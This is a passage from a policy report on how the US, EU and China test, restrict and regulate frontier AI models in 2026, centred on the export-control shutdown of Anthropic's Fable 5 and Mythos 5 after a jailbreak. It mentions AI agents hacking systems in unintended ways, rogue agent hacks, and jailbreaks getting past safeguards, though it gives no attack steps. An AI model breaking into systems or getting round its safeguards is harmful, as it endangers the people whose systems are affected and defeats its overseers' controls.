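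A developer may therefore deal with CAISI under its own agreement and with the NSA under the order. CAISI plays some part in the new framework, but public reports don't explain how the two agencies divide the work. As of May, CAISI also had no permanent legal basis. Some lawmakers had drafted bills to give it one, but none had passed.

The centre has changed its name twice. According to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, it began as the AI Safety Institute and became CAISI in June 2025, when the Commerce Department told it to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations. By October 12, 2026, it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The new name fits a September 29 order for agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

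Reports of the new name mention no new legal duties, but they do describe a change in supervision. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing The Information, described a plan to move three senior officials to the White House, where they would answer to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The move could get test results to decision-makers faster, but it would also put the testers under people with a political stake in the results, at a time when the centre has stopped publishing its research. Some work still appears through partners. In October, the AI company Scale released a chemistry benchmark developed with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

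UK AISI also depends on developers' cooperation. Its published results show that it has received an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview and, from OpenAI, versions of its models with the cyber safeguards off and a set of malicious requests for testing GPT-5.5. AISI publishes many of its methods and failures, including the misconfigured router on Zero Energy, so outsiders can judge how much a result proves. Its budget is far larger than CAISI's, but it may still miss things that the NSA can test with secret knowledge. In August it was unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner under the US framework, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

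### Anthropic's commitments of June 30

Anthropic made four commitments on the day the government lifted its export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5:

- It will give designated government partners early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security. The partners can test both the models and their safeguards before broad release, with Anthropic staff working alongside them.
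- It will notify the government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, share the safeguards it builds in response, and send its threat intelligence reports before publishing them.
- It will set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for government testing.
- It will work with the government and other developers on a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

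The first commitment includes safeguards, which fills the main gap in section 3. The offer of computing power is useful to a centre with $10 million a year, although a tester that relies on a developer's computers is less independent of that developer. In the announcement, Anthropic does not set a minimum number of days for testing, promise to delay a launch if the testers find a serious fault, or say who decides whether a model "materially" advances capabilities.

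Anthropic had strong reasons to be generous that day because it had just lost more than two weeks of sales of its best models. It also wants its rivals to carry the same burden, and in the same announcement it called for strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers. It said there that it had worked with the government for ten weeks as officials developed the approach in the June order. Its experience probably improved the design, but a company that helps write a process may also end up with one that suits it better than its competitors.

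### The White House Accord of September 29

Trump and the heads of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* sets out the four layers of control they agreed to. Each company will monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee all this.

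The accord covers unauthorised action, a danger that section 3 does not mention. The companies promise to ensure that their models do not hack or enter systems "in unintended ways". A test before release may miss this behaviour, because an agent can behave well in a short trial and then break into a system during a long task months later. The accord's monitoring continues after release.

But the accord doesn't give the government a test of its own. It names no common auditor or method, so the six companies could choose auditors who look for different things. AP reports that developers can limit an outside evaluator's access or stop using the evaluator, and that the administration has not said how it will monitor compliance. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that the accord is "morally binding" but creates no new regulatory requirements.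 According to the accord's text, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), it may make sense to turn these steps into law as the technology develops.

On October 4 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and report within 120 days, or by February 1, 2027, counting from the announcement, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The group will also work on standards and review how companies report hacks, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. The testing arrangements may therefore change again soon.

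### Arguments for voluntary testing

Voluntary testing can start quickly. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations while the bills to give it a basis in law were still drafts, and the agencies say they finished the framework in 60 days. But critics can reply that a framework isn't much use while companies don't know whom to call, which was apparently still the case five weeks after the deadline.

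Government testers also bring knowledge that developers lack. They may know which flaws a hostile state is exploiting, or be able to try a model against a copy of a classified network. Microsoft's head of responsible AI said that CAISI's national security expertise complements the company's own tests. This is a good argument for government testing, whether voluntary or mandatory, because a law could protect secrets too. Supporters of voluntary testing can argue that willing companies give more help. A developer under a legal duty might hand over the minimum, while under the current agreements developers have provided models with their safeguards removed and staff to explain them.

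Developers also avoid the delay and cost of a licence, and delay affects defenders too. Google says early testers used Argon to find a flaw exposing personal information in software that hospitals around the world use, and that other advanced models had missed it. If licensing had delayed Argon by months, that flaw would probably have stayed open longer. However, the testers found it during a restricted release, so the example supports early access for defenders more than early access for everyone.

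Some opponents of regulation doubt that the scheme is really voluntary. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called it a "de facto licensing regime" in Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*. In *Trump AI Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine asks whether the government could use early access to extract concessions. The June export controls made that worry reasonable, because a company that saw a rival lose its main product for more than two weeks may not feel free to decline an invitation, whatever the order says about licensing.

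### Arguments against it

Section 3 sets no consequences for a developer that refuses testing or launches a model after a bad result, which is its most obvious weakness. Defenders of the scheme can reply that large companies feel pressure to cooperate because they want government contracts and goodwill, the same pressure that worries Thierer. But that pressure works best on companies that already cooperate. A developer with weak safeguards has more to lose from a test and more reason to avoid one, so the models the government tests may be safer than the ones it doesn't.

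In Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models*, Diana Kelley, security chief of Noma Security, said that voluntary security programmes work only when they create real accountability. As an example, she said that outside researchers' reporting of software vulnerabilities matured after companies set up reporting channels, timelines and legal protection for the researchers. Rajeev Gupta, co-founder of the insurer Cowbell, thought the government could not oversee these models alone and suggested a joint body funded by developers and backed by regulatory authority.

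Another complaint is that companies are treated unevenly. Only a handful attended the briefing, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), and smaller and open-source developers fear that customers will come to prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. A company that has seen neither the threshold nor the framework can't tell how close it is to the threshold. This weakens a defense the administration could offer, that few companies can build a model near the threshold and the others have nothing to submit. Semafor reports that some in the industry worry such companies won't volunteer because they know too little about what they would be joining.

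Secrecy also makes the results hard to trust. Classifying the test tasks is reasonable, because a public list could show attackers which methods work, and developers could train their models to do well or badly on it. But this doesn't justify withholding everything. AISI publishes success rates and test conditions without attack instructions, and the US government could do the same, or at least say which models it has tested.

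The Federation of American Scientists proposes a compromise in which federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, would check the evaluations and NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners. These centres already have secure facilities and take no money from the developers they would assess. But they depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the agency whose work they were checking. The Federation accepts that adding another assessor would take extra time, which would be hard to find within 30 days.

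Officials could fix many of these problems without a new law by agreeing terms with each developer before testing starts. The terms would specify the checkpoint, the safeguards in place, the number of days, the computing budget and what the government may publish. They should also cover whether testers can attack the model again after the developer repairs it, and whether the developer will wait for the result before releasing it. A developer could still refuse to sign, but officials would then know before the release that they had no test to rely on.

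## Ordering a model withdrawn: the US export-control order of June 2026

Testing agreements are of little use once a model is on the market and its developer disagrees that it is dangerous. The US government faced this situation in June 2026, within three days of the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It had no law designed for withdrawing an AI model, so it used export controls. Both models were offline within hours. But officials gave Anthropic no written evidence, the legal basis is doubtful, and the controls stayed in place for 18 days because of a jailbreak that may have given attackers nothing new.

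### From the launch to the shutdown

Anthropic launched both models on Tuesday, June 9. A source close to the company said that Anthropic had notified the government of the launch several times and that officials had not objected (Axios, *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

But some officials already distrusted Anthropic. The administration had approved 111 organisations, many of them overseas, for access to Mythos, and Anthropic then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The company named in other news reports has denied any such link, and a source close to Anthropic said Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the NSA was pressing for emergency export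 controls even before Fable 5 came out.

On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials, and later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, about the jailbreak his researchers had found. He added that he was worried about the hacking skills of every leading model, not just Anthropic's. At least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning, though Axios does not say what they reported.

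Senior officials met on Friday morning. At 1pm, according to an Anthropic source, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat" that it did not explain. Cai and Haslett (2026) report in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* that Amodei took part in three calls with about half a dozen senior officials. He argued that the jailbreak was narrow, asked for more time and information, and did not agree to withdraw the model. According to *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision".

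Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21pm and disabled both models for all customers that evening. Willison (2026), a programmer who ran a script to record the cutoff, lost access to Fable 5 at 9:59pm.

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington over the weekend, but by Tuesday the talks had stalled. On June 26 Lutnick allowed the company to restore Mythos 5 to certain trusted partners, more than 100 US companies and federal agencies according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, stayed blocked for several more days. This makes some sense because officials knew who would be using Mythos 5, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable 5. Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on July 1.

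### How a licence requirement became a worldwide shutdown

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department power over exports of technology with both civilian and military uses, and the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the detailed rules. An exporter normally consults those rules to see whether its product needs a licence. But BIS can also tell a single company that it now needs one by sending it an "is informed" letter, which a Harvard Law Review blog essay describes as a confidential written notice. BIS does not have to publish a new rule first, so the requirement can take effect the day the letter arrives.

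News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the main requirement, that Anthropic obtain an individual licence before exporting or transferring either model to any destination worldwide or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. The requirement also covered deemed exports, which are releases of controlled technology to foreign nationals inside the United States that the government treats as exports. Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties for breaking the rule.

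If a hospital in Ohio used Fable 5 to maintain its website and one of its programmers were Canadian, Lutnick's letter would require Anthropic to get a licence before she could send the model a request. But Anthropic would see only the hospital's account, not who was using it. Keeping her away from the chat window wouldn't be enough, because other software at the hospital may send her work to the model automatically. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned companies about such indirect connections in National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

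Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, and its own foreign employees lost access too. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) notes that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose. The shutdown did make the order's effects obvious to every customer, but Anthropic would have risked prosecution by keeping its US customers online. When Lutnick cleared Mythos 5 for trusted partners, he exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's as well, apparently accepting that a company can't easily separate its staff by nationality.

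### Whether using a hosted model counts as an export

A customer of a hosted model receives its answers but not its parameters. Reddie explains that access to a capability crosses the border, while the technology itself usually stays in the United States. Lawyers disagree about whether export law covers such access.

Lutnick relied on two provisions. One, in the 2018 act, lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other, in BIS's rules, lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that military-intelligence users in countries such as China or Russia will get hold of an item. The law firm Mayer Brown, writing in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, identifies several problems with applying these provisions to Fable 5 and Mythos 5:

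- In 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS issued advisory opinions that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. The opinions are still on its website.
- A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access. BIS would hardly need the bill if it already had that power.
- The act defines "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item. Lutnick did not identify the other item.
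- The military-intelligence rule concerns particular countries, but Lutnick applied it to every foreign person in the world, including citizens of close allies.

The government has answers to some of these points. BIS wrote its opinions long before any cloud service could write exploits on request. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities give the fear of foreign military use a factual basis. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the legal authority plausible but calls the facts murky. The government can also argue that a law covering only the parameters would miss much of the danger, because a foreign intelligence officer who can use Mythos 5 remotely doesn't need its parameters to attack a hospital.

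That is a good reason for Congress to extend the law, but it doesn't show that the existing law already goes that far. A narrower theory is that some of a model's answers are themselves controlled technology, for example when they contain working exploit code. But the government would then need to control only those answers, not the Canadian programmer's request for help with a spreadsheet. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Courts have also treated published code as protected speech, which raises a constitutional question. Overall, the government has a plausible claim to control exports of a model's parameters but a weak claim to control every request a foreigner sends to the model.

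Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order set aside, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's powers. Lifting the controls restored the company's access, so a court may have little left to decide.

In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), House members also asked whether the department had carried out the interagency process and public notice that, in their reading, the act requires before it can control an emerging technology. BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that the law required none, according to S&P Global (2026). Officials from several agencies had joined the calls with Amodei, so the Commerce Department did not act alone. But a formal review would have left a record of who assessed the evidence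 and what they concluded.

### The government's case

Amazon's warning deserved attention because the company had a lot to lose by giving it. It had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and sold access to Fable 5 through its own cloud business. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that officials had also consulted the NSA about the findings and felt they had "proof".

Anthropic's own statements made the warning more alarming. Since April the company had said publicly that models of this class were too good at hacking for general release, and when it launched Fable 5 it said that some jailbreaks were to be expected. An official who believed both statements had little reason on June 12 to assume that the first serious report was harmless. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, argues more generally that a government that waits for proof that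 a model adds something new may act too late, because nobody can take back a capability once it has spread.

Officials also had no procedure to follow, because the voluntary testing framework was not due until August. Anthropic, which had helped officials develop the framework, could have waited two months and released Fable 5 under it, but no law required this and the government had apparently not asked for it.

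The administration says it tried persuasion before issuing the order. According to the Miami Herald, David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, wrote that officials had asked Dario Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that "Dario refused". In Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), senior officials describe the controls as a last resort. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic was "overly confident", and that the order "would have never happened" if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

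The last point is probably the best criticism of Anthropic's conduct. A voluntary pause of two or three days would have hurt the company far less than the order did, and government testers could have used the time to compare Fable 5 with weaker models. But officials had given Amodei 90 minutes and no written evidence. He declined to promise a withdrawal on those terms, which is different from refusing to fix a fault.

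The jailbreak also doesn't explain why the order covered Mythos 5, whose users already had the cyber safeguards lifted. Lutnick's stated reason was broader. Freifeld and Shepardson report in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* that he feared military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use both models. Hoefer mentions a single-source report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says officials never raised this with the company. If the report is right, officials had a much better reason to restrict Mythos 5 than Amazon's findings. But they could have dealt with that danger by cutting off the group and checking the list of partners, without taking Fable 5 away from the public.

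### Anthropic's reply and the open letter

On the evening of the order, Anthropic published its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis of the order, and it argued that other public models could do the same. It also argued that if a narrow jailbreak were generally enough reason to withdraw a product used by hundreds of millions of people, essentially all new releases of frontier models would stop.

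In its June 12 statement, Anthropic described only the discovery of a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. The company added in its June 30 announcement that in one case Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating an exploit. Officials who had seen Amazon's report could reasonably have thought that Anthropic was playing it down.

The warning about halting all releases is right if any narrow jailbreak justifies a withdrawal, because testers keep finding jailbreaks in every leading model. An administration official described a higher standard to Axios, under which only models at the level of Mythos or above count as national security threats. Few models had reached that level in June, but more will as rivals catch up.

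In its statement, Anthropic said the government should have the legal power to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", but objected that this order met none of those standards.

Two days later, security experts sent an open letter, "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections", to Lutnick and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised it on a website called Free Fable. SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* counted 126 signatures, including those of a former NSA official responsible for AI and the chief executive of the security company Sophos. The letter had nearly 150 signatures by June 16, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

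The signatories called Mythos-class models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. They argued that Amazon's jailbreak had only unblocked secure code review, which defenders do every day, and that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind. They asked the government to lift the order and to regulate AI through a democratic process that relies on scientific evidence and imposes no more restrictions than safety requires.

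Even some people who opposed the order criticized the letter. Davi Ottenheimer, a security veteran, accused some signatories of playing down Mythos's abilities after earlier presenting it as a threat. Zack Korman, who co-founded an AI security company, thought the letter was contradictory and noted that most defenders couldn't get access to Mythos anyway. Many of the signatories also work for companies that want the best models for their own products.

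Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security. She told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with the report's contents, since the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders ask. Anthropic chose her as a reviewer, so her opinion isn't fully independent, but it is more specific than most public comments on the case. The administration used the label "radical Democrat" to dismiss a researcher whom Anthropic had consulted, but that label doesn't address the technical point.

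### Ad hoc policy and the need for speed

Christopher Padilla ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush. In CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*, he welcomes the end of the controls but says the administration's record on AI shows "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking". He thinks the Biden administration's proposed AI rules were flawed and too complex, but at least predictable. He also finds the current policy inconsistent, because the bureau that stopped Fable 5 lets companies sell advanced AI chips to China in return for a share of the revenue.

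The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* adds that the order amounts to the mandatory approval that Trump's executive order had disclaimed ten days earlier. It also objects that the government applied export controls selectively to a company it disliked. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Sacks denies any connection, and the warnings from Amazon and the NSA offer another explanation for the order. But the government had published no criteria, so it couldn't show that it would have treated another company the same way.

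A defender of the order could reply that no other power would have worked that afternoon. The executive order offered only a voluntary process, and a new regulation or law would have taken months. Reddie mentions rules for arms exports and declared emergencies as alternatives, but these don't fit a commercial chatbot any better. If the jailbreak had given users access to Mythos 5's full abilities, issuing a quick order on doubtful authority might have been better than waiting until September for a lawful one.

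The need for speed justifies a fast tool, but not the lack of criteria for using it, because officials could have decided in advance which test results or jailbreaks would lead to a restriction and still have acted within hours when one turned up. Hoefer points out that CAISI already evaluates leading models, but no published standard links its findings to consequences. Mayer Brown suggests in Mondaq that BIS could list the technical features of worrying models in a holding category that its rules already contain. Developers would then know before a launch whether a model was close to the threshold for restriction.

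### The order as a procedure

Anthropic had to guess which report the order was based on, and could respond on the substance mainly because Amazon had told it about the jailbreak. Officials may have had secret intelligence that they couldn't put in a letter, but Amazon's report was not secret from Anthropic, so they could have named it and said what they thought it proved. They could also have briefed Anthropic employees with security clearance on any secret intelligence.

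The 90-minute deadline set in the 1pm call would have run out at 2:30pm, and the letter arrived nearly three hours later. The delay gave both sides time to talk, but customers had no warning. A hospital that had built Fable 5 into its systems would have found out when its requests failed. Very short notice makes sense if attackers are about to use a jailbreak, since a public warning could prompt them to act sooner. Officials have published no evidence that anyone was about to use this jailbreak.

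The government had narrower options, such as restricting Fable 5 alone or exempting allies and Anthropic's staff from the start. It could also have asked Anthropic to send every request to find or repair flaws to Opus 4.8 until the tests were finished. That would have annoyed programmers but let other users keep the model. The worldwide ban on foreigners was also a poor fit for the stated fear of Chinese and Russian intelligence because, according to Axios, Anthropic already blocked access from adversary countries. A spy might evade that block by posing as a customer elsewhere, but officials could have asked for stricter identity checks.

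How long a restriction should last depends on what testers learn while it is in force. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a serious jailbreak would do 100 units of harm a day and that a shutdown does 5 units of harm a day to honest users. The shutdown is then justified only if the chance that the jailbreak is serious is above 5 percent. If officials put that chance at 10 percent, the shutdown prevents 10 units of expected harm a day and is worthwhile. If tests then show that weaker models can do the same things, and the chance falls to 1 percent, the shutdown prevents only 1 unit a day and should end. Officials could therefore have been right to act on June 12 but wrong to continue for 18 days. If the order had expired after, say, 72 hours unless officials renewed it with new evidence, they would have had to reconsider it.

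**Terms for lifting the order.** Lutnick imposed the requirement "until further notice". Sacks wrote that the problem "should be easily resolved", but Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials were insisting on safeguards nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to build. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that officials promised to lift the restrictions once Anthropic had addressed their concerns, but that it was unclear what the company had to do. A usable condition would have named a test, a tester and a deadline, such as giving CAISI a week to compare the jailbroken model with weaker ones.

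### What each side conceded, and what came after

Anthropic maintained that the jailbreak was minor, but still made its classifier stricter to block it. Moussouris had predicted that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders. If the government lifted the controls in exchange for the commitments Anthropic made on June 30, it gained much more than a fix for one jailbreak. Padilla calls this kind of bargaining transactional.

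The government dropped any demand for perfect safeguards when it accepted the new classifier, which does not stop every attempt. It also withdrew the licence requirement completely instead of issuing a licence with conditions. But it did not concede that it had lacked the authority or the evidence, and Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, although no law requires such approval. The law firm Spencer Fane aptly titled its analysis of the settlement *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), since BIS could send another letter on the same theory at any time.

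The order affected other developers before it ended. On June 26, without being formally ordered to, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Wingrove and Metz report that it did so under pressure from the administration, which had already told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the government first. OpenAI called the limit a short-term step and released the model more widely in July.

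Outsiders can't easily tell how often the government uses or threatens this power. BIS sends "is informed" letters confidentially, and the public learned of this one because Anthropic announced it and journalists obtained a copy. A company that received a similar letter before launching a model could delay the launch and give another reason.

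## Writing binding rules

The US government used export controls against Fable 5 because it had no law designed for withdrawing a model. Legislators can instead set duties that every developer knows before launching a model. The European Union has a law of this kind and began enforcing it in August 2026. California and New York have passed narrower laws, China has published a draft that mainly controls which technology leaves the country, and Britain has no such law.

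| Rule | Which models | Main duty | Enforcer | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, enforceable since August 2, 2026 | General-purpose models with systemic risk | Test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents, secure it against theft | European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; withdrawal of the model |
| China's draft export catalogue, October 2026 | AI attack tools, and large models above any one of three thresholds | Do not export the first; get a licence to export the second | Ministry of Commerce | Penalties in existing export law |
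| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report incidents | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 1, 2027 | Frontier models from large developers | Publish a safety plan; report incidents within 72 hours | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

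Operations are the arithmetic steps a computer performs during training. Lawmakers count them because the total is a rough guide to how capable a model will be.

### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with systemic risk. The definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* covers risks that come from a model's high-impact capabilities, significantly affect the EU market or public safety, and can spread at scale. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. A model can therefore come under these duties without being tested for hacking ability.

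Developers of these models must evaluate them for systemic risks, assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from cyber and physical threats, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The evaluation must include adversarial testing. The European Commission's *Recital 114*, part of the Act's preamble, adds that developers should evaluate a model before they first put it on the market. It allows either their own staff or independent outsiders to attack the model, so an official can't assume that anyone outside the company has tried to break the safeguards.

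Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists cyber offence and loss of control among the risks that developers must address. These cover both misuse and unauthorised action.

The Arabic news site عرب 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that open-source models, whose parameters are public, are exempt from some documentation duties unless they have systemic risk. It also reports that models already on the market when the duties began in August 2025 get a transition period. That period doesn't cover Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which came out later.

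### The Code of Practice on hacking and jailbreaks

The Act doesn't specify how long testers should attack a safeguard or how well the safeguard must resist attack. The details are in a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the EU published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed it. CSET expects signatories to face less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways.

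Cyber attacks are one of the four systemic risks in the Code, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. The Code's description of cyber offence includes making attacks much easier for unskilled people and making skilled attackers much more effective, for example by automating how they find vulnerabilities and write exploits. This is close to capability gain.

Signatories also promise safeguards that are sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking. Developers largely decide what counts as sufficient, because the Code's first commitment (as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu) has each company write its own framework for keeping systemic risks "acceptable".

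OpenAI released GPT-5.6 after blocking the particular universal jailbreaks that AISI had found. The Code sets no minimum number of hours that safeguards must withstand attack, so the Commission couldn't point to a missed target. To challenge the release, it would have to ask why OpenAI judged the remaining risk acceptable, and then show that the answer was inadequate.

The Code is stricter about methods. Under its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), signatories accept that they will often need at least state-of-the-art methods, unless a less advanced one can conclusively rule out the risk. After AISI published its automated method for generating universal jailbreaks in February 2026, a developer that tested only with older attacks would have had trouble meeting this standard, even though the Code's text had not changed.

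### The Commission's powers and its first requests

OpenAI and Anthropic told the European Commission about their models' hacking incidents before making them public, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). The Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2, days after Anthropic's announcement. The AI Office first used these powers in late August, when it sent formal requests for information.

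Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests for information, neither of which is a finding that a company broke the law. In one, the Commission asked developers about safety, security, independent outside evaluations and monitoring after release. In the other, it asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. عرب 48 applies the figure of 30 to the safety questions, which probably makes the safety inquiry look much wider than it is. The Commission initially named no recipients, but cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* identifies OpenAI and Anthropic as two of them.

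The Commission's requests for information are binding on developers of general-purpose models. Each request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the Commission must warn the company that it can be fined for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission can also demand measures to reduce the risk and, in extreme cases, restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A recall would not remove copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

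The maximum fine for inadequate safeguards is €15 million or 3 percent of turnover, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion would risk €600 million. Such a company might lose more if its best model were off the European market for a few months, so the power to withdraw a model is probably the greater threat.

To use these powers well, the Commission needs people who can test a model. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* shows how weak the Commission's position was in May. OpenAI had offered it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, but after four or five meetings Anthropic had still not given it access to Mythos, which UK AISI had already tested. The Commission can now insist on an evaluation, and etailment reports that it is building its own secure test environments, which could take many months.

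If the Commission received a report like Amazon's today, it could lawfully ask Anthropic for its test results, run the prompt on Fable 5 and on weaker models, and order a fix if the evaluation raised a serious and substantiated concern. Unlike on June 12, Anthropic would know the legal basis and the questions. But the procedure would probably take weeks, and if attackers were already using a serious jailbreak, officials would need the company to act voluntarily in the meantime.

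### China's draft export ban

On October 16, 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to a catalogue of exports that the government bans or restricts. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, counts 23 AI technologies among them, six for prohibition and 17 for licensing. The comment period ended on November 15, but one part has applied since October 16 and requires exporters to register any listed technology before it leaves China. According to National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026), registration requires only a filing, not approval, and exporters must decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

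The draft would prohibit exports of certain technology for generating malicious code and altering it to evade detection, and of advanced agents intended specifically or primarily for critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. It would require a licence for certain AI tools that find vulnerabilities, since defenders use them too. Anthropic's classifiers similarly separate prohibited requests from high-risk ones.

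News reports often describe the draft as a ban on AI that is *able* to attack critical infrastructure. For agents, at least, the test is what they are for. A general coding model that could break into a hospital would therefore probably escape the prohibition and need a licence only if it met one of the thresholds for large models. There are three, and meeting any one is enough:

- The developer used at least 10²⁶ operations to train the model.
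- The model has at least two trillion parameters.
- The model is "world-leading", which means that it ranks in the global top ten on specified kinds of public evaluation at the time of export.

ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) finds problems with all three thresholds. No released Chinese model had reached the first by October 20, and the largest had used about a fifth as much computing as it requires. Four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, had passed the second, but a developer can stay below it by choosing a slightly smaller design. The third is the vaguest, because the draft doesn't name a ranking body and lets a model qualify on a single measure, such as training efficiency or usage. A model could therefore qualify by being in the top ten for popularity, even if it is mediocre at hacking.

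The draft controls the transfer of a model's parameters, source code and other core technology, but it does not treat ordinary use of a hosted model as an export. The ministry said, in answers reprinted in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), that foreign customers may use even a restricted large model through an app, a website or a programming interface. In June, by contrast, Lutnick required a licence before any foreigner could send Fable 5 a request. The Chinese approach is much easier to apply, but it does not stop a criminal abroad who needs only the model's answers.

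The ministry says it wants to keep these technologies away from hostile groups. ChinaTalk thinks the limits on large models are mainly meant to protect intellectual property, and the exclusion for hosted models fits that explanation better than the ministry's. Developers that publish their parameters would get automatic licences. The ministry says these would be almost immediate, but it has yet to define who qualifies. If nearly every applicant gets one, the licence will do little to stop a dangerous open-weight release.

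### How Chinese developers changed their releases

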